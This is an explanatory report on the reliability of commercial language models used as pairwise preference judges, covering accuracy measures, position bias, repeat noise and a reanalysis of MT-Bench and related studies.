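# Commercial language models as judges of human preference: measuring accuracy, self-inconsistency and flipping noise

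## How a model judges a pair of responses, and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that build LLMs want to know which responses people prefer, but asking people is slow and expensive, so since about 2023 many developers have used another LLM instead. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define this practice broadly as giving a model something to evaluate, together with a context that usually includes a prompt template, and getting back a score, a label or a choice.

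Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, define an LLM judge as a particular model combined with a particular template, because models react strongly to the wording of their instructions. GPT-4o with two different templates is therefore two judges, and one may be good and the other bad.

### One pair, two prompts

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Wei and colleagues give a typical example from HH-RLHF-Helpfulness, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. Someone asks for the rules of basketball. One response explains that two teams of five play, each team tries to get the ball through the other's hoop, and the higher score wins. The other says only that the goal is to shoot the ball through the hoop "in the most skillful way". The human evaluators chose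 the fuller response, and that choice is the human preference label.

To have a model judge a pair of responses, a developer pastes them into a template along with the question. In one template that Wei and colleagues tested, the developer asks which response is more helpful and requests a one-sentence comparison, followed by a new line containing only "A" or "B". A script reads the letter. The developer can then swap the order of the two responses and ask again.

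| | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What are the rules to basketball? | What are the rules to basketball? |
| Response A | Two teams of five; higher score wins | Shoot the ball through the hoop, skilfully |
| Response B | Shoot the ball through the hoop, skilfully | Two teams of five; higher score wins |
| Letter that matches the human label | A | B |

When the two responses swap places, a judge that responds only to content should pick the opposite letter. A script that compares the raw letters will count this judge as inconsistent, which is an easy bug to introduce. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, handles this by changing A to B and B to A after a swap and leaving ties unchanged.

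Templates differ in the answers they allow. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, require the model to answer with a single character and no explanation. Gu and colleagues describe templates with two options, three options (adding a tie) and four options (splitting the tie into "both good" and "both bad"). Wei and colleagues removed the tie option from every template they tested because their human labels contained no ties.

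### Why developers use commercial models

People use language models as judges mainly to save money and time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) rates LLM judges as cheap, fast and easy to scale, and human evaluation as expensive, slow and hard to scale. It also rates humans higher on subjective nuance. This is a drawback for LLM judges because a preference between two chatbot answers often depends mostly on nuance.

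Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. At those prices, one comparison with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including reasoning, would cost 2.8 cents. Judging 1,000 pairs in both orders would cost about $56.

Another reason to choose commercial models, according to Wei and colleagues, is that their makers have already trained them extensively on human preferences, so they can approximate those preferences. In 2024, research comparing training methods mostly used commercial models as judges. A researcher might train one copy of a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback and another by direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Both copies answer the same prompts, and the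 judge picks a winner each time. A copy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a second use, learning from AI feedback, in which the judge's verdicts become training data.

Commercial models still serve as pairwise judges. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 compares answers from different configurations of a system that looks up documents before it responds. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a configuration wins only if both verdicts favor it. Public leaderboards use similar comparisons. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, examines Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an early version of GPT-4.

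### Three failures

The judge may disagree with people even when it is consistent. Given the basketball pair, it might choose the one-line answer every time, in either order. Ba and colleagues collected verdicts from 17 models on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and took the majority vote. The vote disagreed with the human label on about 34% of the test pairs. Adding more models may not fix this, because models with overlapping training data can share a mistake. Human labels also contain errors, so not all of these disagreements are the models' mistakes.

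The judge may also give different verdicts on an identical prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) isolates this failure by keeping the question, both responses, the prompt and the settings fixed and measuring how much the verdict varies over repeated trials. The verdict varies because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one. The temperature setting controls how random this draw is. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the model should in principle take the most likely token every time.

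Even at temperature zero, a judge can change its verdict. Ayyagari ran four commercial judges ten times each at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects this happens because cloud servers process many requests together, which can alter rounding inside the model, but did not test that explanation. Some newer models no longer offer a choice of temperature. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the parameter unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic likewise tells developers to omit it for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who uses these models as judges has to measure their randomness, because lowering the temperature to reduce it is not an option.

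Finally, the verdict may depend on the order in which the responses appear. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini compare school texts for readability, with every pair shown in both orders. The model preferred the same text both times for 80% of pairs. This figure was 66% for the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% for the quarter with ratings furthest apart. When its preference changed with the order, the model almost always favoured the first text in this collection, but the second text in another collection, of student essays. Position bias, a systematic preference for one position, is therefore hard to treat as a fixed trait of a model that a developer could look up and correct for.

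A swap test alone cannot distinguish an order effect from a random flip; that takes repeated runs in each order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes the inconsistencies recorded by its own swap-based measure to both position bias and randomness in the judge.

### The measures, on ten invented items

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of responses and must answer A or B for each. The developer runs each pair twice with the response humans preferred as A, using the same prompt both times, and then once with that response as B.

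| Item | Human choice is A, run 1 | Human choice is A, run 2 | Human choice is B | Preference across the two orders (run 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
| 2 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
| 3 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
| 4 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
| 5 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
| 6 | A | A | B | Human choice both times |
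| 7 | A | A | A | Whichever came first |
| 8 | A | A | A | Whichever came first |
| 9 | B | A | B | Whichever came second |
| 10 | B | B | A | Rejected response both times |

Single-order accuracy is the share of items on which the judge picks the human choice when that choice is always in the same position. In run 1, it is 8/10 with the human choice first and 7/10 with the human choice second.

Acc_both is the share of items on which the judge picks the human choice in both orders. Only items 1 to 6 qualify, so it is 0.60.

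Acc_random is the accuracy from picking one of the two orders at random for each item. On average it equals the mean of the two single-order accuracies, here 0.75. A single draw could give an accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90, depending on which orders are picked for items 7, 8 and 9.

Repeat disagreement is the probability that two runs on an identical prompt give different verdicts. The two runs with the human choice in place A differ only on item 9, which gives an estimate of 0.10.

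Swap disagreement is the probability that the judge prefers a different response when the order of the two is reversed. That happens on items 7, 8 and 9, so the estimate is 0.30. The result on item 9 is doubtful because it depends on which run is used. Had the developer used run 2 instead of run 1, the judge would have been right on that item in both orders, Acc_both would have been 0.70, and swap disagreement would have been 0.20.

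Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that would arise if each rater handed out labels at random, at their usual frequencies. Then:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the twenty verdicts from run 1 and the swapped order, the human label is A ten times and B ten times. The judge prints A eleven times and B nine, and matches the human label fifteen times. So p_o = 0.75, p_e = 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.50, and kappa = 0.50.

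Computing kappa from one column is a mistake, because if the human choice is always A, p_e equals p_o and kappa is 0 whether the judge's accuracy is 80% or 20%. Pooling both orders fixes p_e at 0.50, which makes kappa equal to 2 × Acc_random − 1. Kappa is more useful to a developer when the labels are unbalanced or include ties, or when both raters are models, as in *LLMAdBench*.

### What a useless judge scores

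These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A judge that tosses a fair coin has a 50% chance of being right in each order, and so a 25% chance of being right in both. A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one order on every item.

| Judge | Acc_both | Acc_random | Repeat disagreement | Swap disagreement | Kappa, both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
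| Tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always picks the first response | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always picks the longer summary | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The invented judge | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A coin flip is an easy baseline to beat. In the sample of summaries that Wei and colleagues used, people preferred the longer summary in 57.5% of pairs. A script that counts words would therefore score 0.575 on both accuracy measures with perfect consistency, so consistency is not evidence of judgment. The best of their judges built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, reached an Acc_both of 0.566 on the same data.

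### From two accuracies to swap disagreement

Many papers publish accuracy but leave out swap disagreement. If a paper gives both Acc_both and Acc_random, and the judge could not declare a tie, a reader can recover it. Let *a* be the share of items on which the judge is right in both orders, *d* the share on which it is right in exactly one, and *w* the share on which it is wrong in both. These add up to 1. Acc_both is *a*. Choosing an order at random gets half of the *d* items right, so Acc_random is on average *a* + *d*/2. With only two possible answers, being right in exactly one order is the same thing as changing preference after the swap. Hence:

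swap disagreement = *d* ≈ 2 × (Acc_random − Acc_both)

For the invented judge this gives 2 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.30, which matches the count. With published figures the result is approximate, because Acc_random comes from an actual random draw and because papers round. The equality fails when the judge declares ties. A judge might pick the rejected response in one order and declare a tie in the other, so its verdict changes although it was right in neither order. If ties count as wrong answers, the formula gives a lower bound.

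The best judge that Wei and colleagues found for summaries was GPT-4o with the template from the original paper on direct preference optimization. It had an Acc_both of 0.667 and an Acc_random of 0.737, so its swap disagreement was about 0.14. The remainder, *w*, is about 0.19, so on roughly a fifth of the pairs this judge preferred the summary that people had rejected, whichever order it saw. Swapping the responses doesn't change the judge's choice on those pairs, so finding these errors requires human labels.

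Judges with nearly equal Acc_random can differ widely in swap disagreement. On the chat data, Wei and colleagues report an Acc_random of 0.657 for one judge built on GPT-4o-mini and 0.659 for one built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The judges' Acc_both figures are 0.594 and 0.458, so swap disagreement is about 0.13 for the GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.40 for the other. Wei and colleagues rank judges by Acc_both for this sort of reason, and by that measure the GPT-4o-mini judge is well ahead.

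The ranking of the judges is less clear for a developer who discards every verdict that changes with the order of the responses. On the remaining pairs, the GPT-3.5-turbo judge agrees with people about 77% of the time and the GPT-4o-mini judge about 68%. But the developer has to discard 40% of the GPT-3.5-turbo judge's pairs, and if Brocai and Becker's result carries over to chat, these are disproportionately the close ones.

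## MT-Bench in 2023: high agreement with people, low consistency under swapping

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how much the order of two responses could affect an early judge's verdicts. They took answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, and had ChatGPT score each answer in a pair from 1 to 10. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 66 when it came second. They had instructed the judge not to let the order affect its judgment and had set the temperature to zero.

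Wang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 as the judge, and with a weaker opponent for Vicuna, Alpaca-13B.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2 of 80 | 66 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 30 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 41 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 37 of 80 |
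| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 74 of 80 | 74 of 80 | 4 of 80 |

ChatGPT leaned toward the second answer and GPT-4 toward the first. The changes in the last column include moves from a win to a tie, meaning equal scores, as well as full reversals.

Part of the inconsistency came from the prompt template. When Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT name the better answer instead of scoring each one, swapping the answers changed 50% of its verdicts on the ChatGPT–Vicuna pairs, down from 82.5%. Three of the researchers labeled the same pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 matched their majority vote only 52.7% of the time when it judged each pair once, in a random order. Asking for the explanation before the scores, and averaging three samples in each order, raised this to 62.5%.

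*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) cites this work but is much more hopeful, concluding that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. The team repeated the figure in its public announcement, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The figure is correct but covers only comparisons in which both GPT-4 and the person had a clear preference.

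### The questions and the voters

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math, coding and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B had no chat training, so some of the comparisons were lopsided.

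Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes, with each person judging at least 20 questions. They were asked to use the tie button sparingly. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's reasoning. They called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Anyone reusing the votes should check whether they are first or revised choices, since revised votes would inflate agreement with GPT-4.

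Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The main judges they tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. All three are long out of date, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

### Swapping two similar answers

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice. They showed each judge the 80 resulting pairs of similar answers in both orders. They then repeated the test with few-shot prompting, putting three worked examples in the prompt: one where answer A wins, one where answer B wins and one tie.

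| Judge | Worked examples | Consistent | Leaned to first | Leaned to second | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | none | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | none | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |

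Without examples, all three judges strongly favored the first answer. The test is hard because even people sometimes cannot tell two such answers apart. But the template allowed ties, so a judge that found the answers equally good could have declared a tie both times and counted as consistent.

Claude-v1's bias came partly from the assistants' names. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned toward the second answer instead. They concluded that it favored whichever answer was labeled "Assistant A".

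The worked examples made every judge more consistent, but they shifted GPT-3.5 from favoring the first answer to favoring the second. For GPT-4, they made API calls four times as expensive and barely changed its agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues kept the plain prompt for their main experiments.

GPT-4 was more consistent on pairs of answers from different models. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B. Order matters most when the two responses are close in quality, as Brocai and Becker also found with school texts.

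Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on humanities questions to 86% on math and coding. The consistent math verdicts were not necessarily correct. In a separate test of ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Showing it a reference answer cut this to 3 of 20.

### Agreement with and without ties

Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of responses in both orders and recorded a preference only if it chose the same response both times. They then calculated agreement in two ways.

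In the measure of agreement that included ties, the MT-Bench paper kept every comparison and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. Such a verdict therefore agreed with a person who called a tie and disagreed with a person who had a preference.

The agreement figure without ties counts only comparisons in which both the person and GPT-4 preferred one answer. It leaves out every comparison that either of them called a tie, and every one on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

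| Votes | Who is compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | Two people | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and a person | 64% of 3,066 | 87% of 1,944 |
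| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 and a person | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 |
| Chatbot Arena | Claude-v1 and a person | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 |

Every figure above 80% is in the last column. On the first turn of MT-Bench, dropping 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%) raised agreement from 66% to 85%.

Some of the rise in agreement without ties is due to chance, since two judges who answer at random agree 33% of the time with three options and 50% with two. Using these rates as p_e in the kappa formula gives 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without. Most of the improvement therefore remains after correcting for chance, and it comes from which comparisons were dropped.

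Here is an invented example with ten pairs, where X is one response and Y the other.

| Pairs | Person | Judge, in the two orders | Judge's verdict counts as | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | X | X, X | X | Agree | Agree |
| 6 | X | Y, Y | Y | Disagree | Disagree |
| 7 and 8 | X | X, Y | Tie | Disagree | Dropped |
| 9 | Tie | X, X | X | Disagree | Dropped |
| 10 | Tie | X, Y | Tie | Agree | Dropped |

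Agreement is 6/10 (60%) with ties and 5/6 (83%) without them, although the judge's answers are the same in both cases. Acc_both is 5/8, or about 0.63, on the eight pairs where the person had a preference.

The stricter count also has a flaw. In pair 10, the judge contradicted itself but still got credit for agreeing with the person. A judge that always picked the first response would get this credit on every pair that people called a tie.

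Based on the published figures, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 730 of 859 first-turn comparisons (85%) when ties were excluded, and on about 886 of 1,343 (66%) when they were included. The 484 excluded comparisons therefore contained only about 156 agreements. In the other 328 or so, either GPT-4 or the person had a preference and the other did not.

That is enough to put limits on GPT-4's Acc_both, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. If the person had the preference in all 328 cases, Acc_both was 730/1,187, or 0.62. If GPT-4 had it in all of them, Acc_both was 0.85. The same arithmetic on the comparisons between two people suggests that people called a tie about 21% of the time. At that rate, GPT-4's Acc_both would have been roughly 0.69. This is a respectable score for 2023, but a developer who had read only the headline figure would have expected a much higher one.

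Leaving out ties also makes it hard to tell a bad judge from a better one. On the first turn of MT-Bench, Claude-v1 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were excluded, the same rate as GPT-4. But Claude-v1's rate was based on 648 comparisons, against 859 for GPT-4, and its agreement was only 54% when ties were included. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Chatbot Arena votes and concluded that GPT-4 has less position bias, and that the other judges also do well when they give a clear verdict.

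Both conventions are still in use. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) leaves out human ties when it reports raw agreement for newer judges on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (2026) counts a tie when the judge's verdicts in the two orders disagree.

### How far the 85% carries

GPT-4's 85% agreement with people is higher than the 81% between two people, but this does not make GPT-4 a better judge than a person. A judge that reliably sides with the majority will agree with the voters more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with three voters who choose A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among the voters is 1/3. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters, so its agreement with them is 2/3.

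Agreement between human judges is also lower after correcting for chance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes and found an accuracy of 82.7% between human judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can handle more than two raters, was only 0.478.

The 85% average also covers both easy and hard comparisons. When Zheng and colleagues split the votes without ties by pair of models, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most lopsided pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same model would probably see agreement near 70%, and that figure still excludes ties and verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped.

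### One run in each order

The study gives good evidence that GPT-4 usually agreed with people when both had a clear preference, and that all three judges favored the first answer when the two answers were similar. It doesn't estimate how often a judge disagrees with itself when given the same prompt again. A copy of the MT-Bench judging code on Hugging Face calls the judge once for each order of the answers, at temperature zero, and labels any mismatch "inconsistent", whether it came from the order or from a random flip.

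If order had no effect, random flips should favor the first answer about as often as the second. Without worked examples, GPT-4 favored the first answer on 24 of the 80 pairs and the second on 4, which is too uneven to be luck, so order did matter. But we can't tell from these data how many of the 28 mismatches were random.

With worked examples the numbers were 8 and 10. These could come from a judge with no position bias and a lot of random flipping, or from one that consistently favors the first answer on some questions and the second on others. Repeating the same prompt and taking a majority vote would help with random flips, but not with a lean that is the same on every run.

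Haldar and Hockenmaier later ran the missing repeat test on MT-Bench, using three open models and running each three times under identical settings. Even the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the examples. Those models sampled their answers, while Zheng and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, so GPT-4 was probably more consistent in 2023, though by an unknown amount.

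## Repeating and swapping: how to tell random flips from order effects

Lin Shi and colleagues at Dartmouth College ran both tests, repeating and swapping, on 15 judges in *Judging the Judges* (first posted in 2024 and published at the AACL-IJCNLP conference in 2025). Twelve of the judges used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three used Meta's open Llama models.

The judges compared answers to MT-Bench and to DevBench, a benchmark of software development work such as architecture design. Shi and colleagues divided the two benchmarks into 22 tasks and paired every answer with a fixed opponent, which was Vicuna-13B's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave 4,800 verdicts on MT-Bench and 2,240 on DevBench, for a total of about 105,600 across the 15 judges. Seven more open models, covered in an appendix, bring the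 total to about 155,000, which probably explains why the abstract gives a figure of over 150,000 and the main text more than 100,000.

The repeat test was much smaller. On MT-Bench it used 576 verdicts per judge, which works out to 96 pairs, each judged three times in each order at temperature 1.

### Three metrics

Repetition stability (RS) is the share of runs on an identical prompt that give the most common verdict, averaged over all prompts:

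RS = average of (runs giving the most common verdict / all runs)

A judge that answers A, A, B scores 2/3 on that prompt. The scale is easy to misread because 2/3 is the lowest possible score. With three runs and two options, the most common verdict always gets at least two of the three, and a judge that tossed a coin each time would average 0.75.

With three runs, repeat disagreement is 2 × (1 − RS), because when the runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If the judge can also declare a tie, this is an upper bound, because the three runs might give three different verdicts. Shi and colleagues report that capable judges generally have an RS above 0.85, but an RS of 0.85 allows a repeat disagreement of 0.30.

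Position consistency (PC) is the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same preference in both orders:

PC = consistent pairs / all valid pairs = 1 − swap disagreement

Preference fairness (PF) gives the direction of the inconsistency. Let *f* be the number of pairs on which an inconsistent judge leaned to the first response, *s* the number on which it leaned to the second, and *n* the number of all pairs. The raw score is:

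PF_raw = *s* × *s*/(*s* + *f*) − *f* × *f*/(*s* + *f*)

Shi and colleagues then rescale this to run from −1 (always the first response) to 1 (always the second). The formula looks complicated, but *s*² − *f*² equals (*s* − *f*)(*s* + *f*), so the raw score is just *s* − *f*. After rescaling:

PF = (*s* − *f*) / *n*

### What the judges scored

| Judge | MT-Bench RS | MT-Bench PC | MT-Bench PF | DevBench RS | DevBench PC | DevBench PF |
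|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.84 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

Claude 3 Haiku was inconsistent on 77% of DevBench pairs and almost always leaned toward the second response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also leaned clearly toward the second response on DevBench, but had no overall lean on MT-Bench.

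As in the 2023 MT-Bench study, judges were more consistent when one response was much better than the other. Shi and colleagues measured this gap by how far an answering model's win rate against the fixed opponent was from 50%, counting each tie or inconsistent pair as half a win. For every judge, PC was lowest near a 50% win rate and rose toward both extremes. Prompt length made very little difference.

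Part of this pattern is built into the measure. If a judge is inconsistent on 40% of pairs, those pairs alone contribute 20 points to the win rate, which must then be between 20% and 80%, so a very large gap can't occur with low consistency. Brocai and Becker avoided this problem by measuring the gap with human ratings, so the pattern is probably real.

A remedy for position bias can look better than it is if it is tested on answers with large quality gaps, which make inconsistency easier to fix. The December 2024 version of *Judging the Judges* suggests that the tasks used to test one method, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 93% to 97%, had such gaps.

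Brocai and Becker also argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm when the goal is to rank many texts. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, while consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was consistent on just 22% of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78%. This is less reassuring for a developer comparing two versions of one model, because most pairs may be close.

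### Why neither test is enough alone

Shi and colleagues conclude from the high RS scores that the position bias of capable judges is not due to random variation. Checking this requires putting repeats and swaps on the same scale.

Take one pair of responses and call one of them R. Let *a* be the probability that the judge picks R when R is shown first, and *b* the probability that it picks R when R is shown second. The order effect on this pair is *a* − *b*.

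After a swap, the preference changes if the judge picks R in the first order and not in the second, or the reverse:

swap disagreement = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)

Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) when R is first and 2*b*(1 − *b*) when R is second. The average over the two orders is:

repeat disagreement = *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

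swap disagreement − repeat disagreement = (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) − (*a* + *b* − *a*² − *b*²) = (*a* − *b*)²

The difference is exactly the square of the order effect. It is a simple case of a known statistic, half the squared energy distance between two probability distributions.

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6. Swap disagreement is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Repeat disagreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.33. The difference is 0.09, and its square root is the order effect, 0.3. Running the same prompts again would change 33% of verdicts, so a developer who blamed position bias for all of the 42% that changed after a swap would overestimate its effect.

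Very different judges can have the same swap disagreement:

| Judge | *a* | *b* | Swap disagreement | Repeat disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips and an order effect | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Random flips only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Order effect only: picks the first response on 42% of pairs, ignores order on the rest | 1 on the 42% | 0 on the 42% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

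The judge in the middle row has no position bias, so a majority vote over several runs would make it more consistent, but the vote would not help the judge in the last row.

Repeating a comparison without swapping the order of the responses misses position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but was also among the most position-biased. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports a similar result from a small trial, in which 20 models compared responses to one interpersonal dilemma ten times in each order at temperature zero. Thirteen of them never changed their rating within an order, but six of those 13 were consistent across the two orders only half the time.

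That trial compared each of the ten runs in one order with each of the ten in the other, "to factor out spuriously inconsistent couplets". Using all 100 combinations gives a steadier estimate but doesn't remove the random flips. The judge with *a* = *b* = 0.7 would still score 58% on this measure however many times it ran.

Comparing the amount of noise in each order doesn't reveal an order effect either. In a pilot by Ayyagari, one judge's verdicts flipped between runs at a rate of 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, which is good evidence that the judge was about equally noisy in both. But a judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 would also be equally noisy in both orders, even though its preference would usually depend on the order. Ayyagari found the same overall winner in both orders, though the two models compared differed widely in ability.

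### Applying the formula to published scores

RS and PC are enough for a rough estimate of how much of each judge's inconsistency came from order. These are the figures for MT-Bench:

| Judge | Swap disagreement, 1 − PC | Repeat disagreement, 2 × (1 − RS) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| o1-mini | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
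| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same PC, 0.76, but apparently for very different reasons. Almost all of GPT-4o's inconsistency came from order, while most of o1-mini's could be random. On DevBench, o1-mini's swap disagreement (0.16) was also barely higher than its repeat disagreement (0.14). The evidence that position bias is not random is therefore good for GPT-4o, reasonably good for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and weak for o1-mini.

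These estimates are rough because RS comes from 96 pairs and PC from 2,400. If the smaller sample was unusually easy or hard to judge, the subtraction is off. Ties add some uncertainty because the main text of *Judging the Judges* says that only DevBench allowed them, while the appendix treats MT-Bench as the benchmark with ties. The formula still works with ties, but the difference becomes half the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities of the three verdicts when the order is swapped, which is still zero only if order has no effect.

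### Independent runs

The derivation assumes that the runs are independent and that *a* and *b* stay the same. If a provider cached answers and returned the stored one for an identical prompt, the runs would not be independent. The repeats would agree perfectly, and the developer would mistake random flips for order effects. A model update could change *a* and *b*, and if it came between the repeats and the swaps, any change it caused would look like an order effect. Developers can reduce both risks by turning off answer caching and mixing the two orders together in one session.

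Two runs in each order (four calls per pair) are enough to estimate both rates. The formula doesn't assume a single flip probability q. It holds for each pair separately, so it also holds for the averages over all pairs, even if the judge is much noisier on some than on others. With few pairs, the estimated difference can be negative by chance. A dependable verdict on one pair can take many more runs.

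### Order effects that cancel out

A judge can have strong order effects and still have an average position bias of zero. On a single pair, the judge favors the first response with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and the second with probability *b*(1 − *a*), a difference of *a* − *b*. PF averages the order effect (with the sign reversed), so positive and negative effects cancel. The difference between swap and repeat disagreement averages the square of the effect, which is never negative.

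Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.6 on half the pairs, and the reverse on the other half. The order effects are 0.3 and −0.3, so PF is 0, but the average squared effect is 0.09. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first response on half the pairs and the second on the rest also has a PF of 0, although order decided every verdict.

GPT-4's PF of 0.02 on MT-Bench doesn't fully capture this. Combined with its PC of 0.82, it implies that GPT-4 favored the second response on about 10% of pairs and the first on about 8%. The December 2024 version reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the first response on some tasks and the second on others.

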